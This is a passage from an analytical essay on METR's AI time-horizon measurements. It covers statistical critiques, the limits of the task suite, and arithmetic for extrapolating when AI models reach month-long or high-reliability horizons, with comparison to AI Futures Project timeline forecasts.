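However, METR's trend tracks ability closely. Nguyen and Fithian took each frontier AI model's ability (α) from their fuller statistical model, rescaled these abilities to minutes, and compared them with the horizons METR had published. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. They conclude that METR's straight-line method may have been estimating ability, although it reports the result as a task length.

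Some agreement was inevitable, because both series come from the same test results and the rescaling uses two numbers chosen to make them match. They also agree because, if all AI models share a slope and attempt the same tasks, an AI model's weighted success rate over the whole suite determines its estimated ability, regardless of which tasks it completed. This holds whether f is a straight line or a shared spline. The choice of f can change the distances between AI models but not their order, and the flat stretch covers too little of the suite to change the distances much. The link between success rate and estimated ability also explains how one of METR's critics could reproduce the exponential trend from overall success rates alone.

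Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fits do not use release dates. Their result makes METR's plot better evidence of steady growth in ability on these tasks than of a steady doubling rate in task length. They assume that the tasks resemble real work and that human time means the same thing for every task.

### The ceiling of the task suite

The trend line needs a reliable horizon for each new frontier AI model, but METR's suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so it has to build much longer ones. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite.

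Suppose that an AI model completes 25 of the 31 longest tasks, that these all take eight hours, and that the shared slope is 0.84. Its success rate of about 80% on eight-hour tasks then puts its 50% horizon at about 42 hours, longer than any task in the suite. If it completes three more of the tasks, its success rate rises to about 90% and its horizon to about 109 hours. This increase of 1.4 doublings is equivalent to four to six months of progress at METR's recent rates. The horizon also depends on the assumed slope. With 80% success, it is 32 hours if the slope is 1 and 81 hours if the slope is 0.6.

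Leaving out AI models above the ceiling would bias the trend by removing the most capable ones. Their horizons are censored in the same way as the time of a person who has to stop after eight hours. A regression can include a model whose horizon is known only to be above 16 hours by using the probability that the trend line, with its usual scatter, gives a value above 16 hours on the model's release date. Other models are missing for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. METR says it has limited capacity and does not measure every important release, and in August 2026 its page still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

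METR's update of November 2026, whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure", added longer tasks, which raised the upper limit on what it could measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent AI models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. This is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

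METR's original trend was a doubling every seven months, not about every four, as Faisal and Newsroom America both say. Four months is closer to METR's later figure for AI models released since 2023. A fall in the doubling time from 131 to 110 days would not by itself show that progress had accelerated, because METR changed the tasks again. Changing the task suite in January had already shortened the doubling time by more, from 165 to 131 days.

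Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty above 30 minutes should continue for tasks longer than a day. If f has another flat stretch there, horizons could increase quickly with little gain in ability. If f becomes steeper, the doubling time could lengthen while ability keeps growing at the same rate. Fitting only a straight line would not reveal either change.

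The November update also included tests of work that depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR had AI models design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time fitted to automatically scored tasks doesn't measure how quickly AI models are improving at this kind of work.

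## Extrapolating to longer tasks and higher reliability

A measured horizon and a doubling time together give a date for any longer horizon. If an AI model released on date d₀ has a horizon h₀, and the frontier horizon doubles every D days, it reaches a target length H on

date = d₀ + D · log₂(H/h₀)

METR usually extrapolates to 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. The dates below are calculated by assuming that growth continues at the same rate. They are not forecasts, because the formula gives no reason to expect this.

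### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.80 doublings. The table uses METR's doubling times for three periods. It repeats the calculation from 7 hours 38 minutes, Barry's figure for the same AI model after correcting for errors in human times:

| Doubling time | From 11 h 59 min | From 7 h 38 min |
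|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 337 days, January 2027 | 394 days, March 2027 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 497 days, June 2027 | 582 days, September 2027 |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 747 days, February 2028 | 875 days, June 2028 |

The three doubling times give dates up to 410 days apart, while the correction delays each date by only 58 to 128 days. The doubling time matters more than the correction because the target is nearly four doublings away. For a 16-hour target, the dates are at most 45 days apart, but the correction still delays them by 58 to 128 days.

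The correction also lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. With both changes, the middle date moves back by 137 days instead of 85.

An extrapolation can start from the newest AI model or from the fitted trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will build software instead of buying it, starts from the line. Its fit since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches 167 hours in September 2027, with a 90% range from April 2027 to February 2028. That is three months later than the June date in the table, although the doubling time is almost the same, because the line passes through about seven hours when Opus 4.6 came out, well below the model's measured 12. The paper's fit since 2019 reaches 167 hours in November 2028, nine months later than the table.

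Starting from the line is safer if Opus 4.6's horizon is partly luck. But if growth has sped up, a line fitted to many older AI models underestimates the horizons of frontier models. Malo and colleagues tested this by fitting a line only to frontier models released before February 2025. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. An error of that size makes a crossing date 13 months too late at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, though the next error could make the date too early.

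METR extrapolated the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six to seven months, and projected a horizon of 167 hours in 2030. Most of the dates above are two or three years earlier, mainly because horizons have since grown faster than that trend.

The trend can also be checked against a nearer target, a working week of 40 hours. At 131 days per doubling, Opus 4.6's horizon would grow to 40 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and Faisal reports a horizon of about a work week for it. The check is rough because METR had changed its tasks and "about a week" is vague. A horizon of 27 hours would imply a doubling time of 179 days, and one of 60 hours would imply 90 days.

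Even a correct date would not show what an AI model with a 167-hour horizon could do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take months involve other people. METR asks whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. It concludes that the question has no right answer because none of its tasks involves interacting with a person.

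### The 80% horizon and a changing slope

On METR's success curve with slope β, the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes is 7.16 doublings short of 167 hours. At METR's three doubling times, the 80% horizon would take 634, 937 or 1,407 days to reach 167 hours, which would be in November 2027, August 2028 or December 2029.

These dates need the added assumption that future frontier models have the same slope as Opus 4.6. If the slope changes, the 80% date moves even though the 50% date stays at June 2027:

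| Slope when the 80% horizon reaches 167 hours | Doublings of the 50% horizon needed | Date at 130.8 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.80 | April 2029 |
| 0.5 | 7.80 | November 2028 |
| 0.6 (as for Opus 4.6) | 7.16 | August 2028 |
| 0.84 | 6.18 | April 2028 |
| 1.0 | 5.80 | March 2028 |

If the slope drifts, the doubling time of the 80% horizon also changes. Suppose the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in a year. The 80% horizon starts the year 2.5 doublings behind the 50% horizon and ends it 3.3 behind. If the 50% horizon doubles 2.8 times that year, the 80% horizon doubles only twice, about once every 186 days.

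Malo and colleagues fitted a separate line to the 80% horizons instead of assuming a fixed slope. They got September 2028 with data since 2023 and August 2030 with data since 2019. This method assumes that any past drift in the gap between the two horizons will continue.

Forecast dates for a one-month horizon are comparable only if they use the same definition of a month. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed that the 80% horizon doubles every 125 days and predicted a one-month 80% horizon in February 2029. The doubling time came from fits with one slope for all AI models, which give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 96 minutes. Starting from 96 minutes, the horizon reaches one month in February 2029 if a month means 720 clock hours, but in May 2028 if it means 167 working hours.

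### Four trends that fit the past

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Moss's joint analysis of AI models and tasks, described earlier, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time. A quadratic and a power law both allow growth to speed up, and in the fitted power law it did. The fourth shape levels off.

All four trends fitted METR's 228-task data about equally well. Each had an average squared error of 0.067 in predicting success, and their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points. But their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling-off trend almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually pass any threshold.

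Part of the reason may be that Moss's statistical model lets each AI model deviate from the trend. If an AI model does better than the trend predicts, the statistical model estimates a higher ability for it, and can then use its results on most tasks to predict the rest, whichever trend is right. Predicting the newest AI models' results from those of older ones, as Malo and colleagues did, tests the trend's shape more directly, but there are few frontier models to test it on.

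Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The scores differed even less, by at most about three points, and all four curves fit a visible bend in the trend poorly. The refit therefore doesn't support Kwa's expectation, but because of the poor fit it doesn't show that the four shapes are equally plausible either. Moss also doubts that such old data should influence a forecast at all.

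A simpler calculation shows how shapes that agree in the near term can diverge. Suppose that the next doubling after Opus 4.6 takes 130.8 days and that each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

130.8 · (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g) days

For g = 0.9, g = 1 and g = 1.1, the 50% horizon reaches three targets on these dates:

| Target | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
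|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| 125 working years | November 2028 | March 2031 | July 2036 |

The working-month dates are within five months of each other, but the dates for 125 working years span almost eight years. With g = 0.9, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1,308 days, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. Some researchers consider this reasonable because an AI that can do everything people can would have no task length at which it fails half the time.

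Accelerating growth also reduces the effect of the starting horizon on the forecast date. Moss calculated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years, giving equal weight to the quadratic and the power law. The average date was June 2030 for tasks of typical difficulty and April 2031 for randomly chosen tasks. For the newest AI model, these two 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 22. At a constant 131 days per doubling, that difference would delay the date by 1.6 years, but with accelerating growth the delay was about ten months.

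### The growth parameter in the AI Futures forecast

The original AI Futures forecast used METR's horizons to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that would make the leading AI company rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast's Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor works like g in the example above, setting how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, but it measures difficulty in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) instead of days. METR points out that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

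Forecasts also depend on the assumed doubling time. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate from Opus 4.6 onward, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a one-year 80% horizon forward by 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only about six months.

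By August, the group relied less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call disagreement about accelerating horizon growth a huge weakness of the original method. They also doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They kept horizons as one of three methods. The other two are AI company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers), which is their favourite of the three.

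Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. He put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The three methods produced similar dates, which he found reassuring. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing.

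Despite the agreement, a large revision followed less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that milestone, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

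From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. None of the simple extrapolations they list for the new date uses time horizons. METR's range of 2028 to 2050 therefore describes the original forecast, not the latest one.

Future growth is still uncertain, though the uncertainty now depends on other measurements. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their work may contain errors. If horizons began to grow twice as fast in November 2026, the projected date for a horizon of one working month would move from June 2027 to February 2027.

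### Why the mean date is later than the median

When the growth rate is uncertain, the possible dates are skewed in the same way as task durations. Suppose a target is six doublings away, and horizons are equally likely to double once, twice or three times a year. The wait is then six, three or two years, with a median of three years and a mean of 3.7. Although the three rates are evenly spaced, the slowest makes the wait three years longer than the median, while the fastest makes it only one year shorter.

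The median date is the same whether the analyst calculates it from the median rate or takes the median of the dates, because a faster rate always gives an earlier date. This isn't true of the mean. If the doubling time is log-normal with spread σ, so is the wait, and the mean wait is exp(σ²/2) times the median. If there is any chance that growth levels off below the target, as in Moss's fourth trend, the mean wait is infinite, although a 1% chance would barely move the median.

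The August forecasts for an Automated Coder, which assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, have this skew:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

For Kokotajlo, these dates are 5, 15 and 44 months after the forecast. Each interval is about three times the one before, as in a log-normal distribution with σ = 0.86. The mean of that distribution would be 22 months after the forecast, in June 2028, which is seven months later than the median.

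The other two forecasts have longer tails than a log-normal. Lifland's median wait is about four times his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is 13 times his median. His mean date depends on how he spreads the last 10% of probability over the years after 2070, and that spread can't be determined from the three percentiles.

Uncertainty about the growth rate is only part of the explanation. Lifland and Halstead both set their dates later than their statistical model's output to allow for factors it might have missed. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and human labour is projected to slow over time, which spreads the late dates over more years. Evidence for a later date can therefore make a forecaster less certain.

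### Forecasts at 99% success

The choice of success curve has little effect on the 50% trend, but it matters much more at high reliability. The next table takes four of the curves that Barry fitted to Opus 4.6 and calculates the 99% horizon that each one's 50% and 80% horizons imply. It then applies a doubling time of 130.8 days, assuming that the shape of the curve stays the same:

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied 99% horizon | Days to 167 hours at 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
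|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's method) | 19 seconds | 497 | 937 | 1,950 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 12 seconds | 510 | 919 | 2,050 |
| Weibull | 8 seconds | 510 | 942 | 2,120 |
| Logistic, one slope for all AI models | 2 minutes | 564 | 877 | 1,600 |

The 50% dates are within 67 days of each other, and so are the 80% dates. The 99% dates range from mid-2030 to late 2031, a difference of about 520 days.

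More attempts at the same tasks would only partly help. According to Zhao, a 2026 preprint by Mahendrakar argues that constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. It recommends using repeated attempts to measure how success rates vary between tasks, and reporting that variation. But METR usually makes eight attempts per task, and a single failure lowers the observed success rate to 87.5%, so eight attempts can't distinguish a task with a 99% chance of success from one with a 95% chance.

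A direct measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, by METR's estimate, because a narrower set might omit the kind of task that makes an AI model fail. One group for each doubling in length from 10 seconds to 167 hours would mean 16 groups and 4,800 tasks, about 20 times as many as in METR's January suite. Timing one person on each task in the longest group would take about 50,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts on the original suite.
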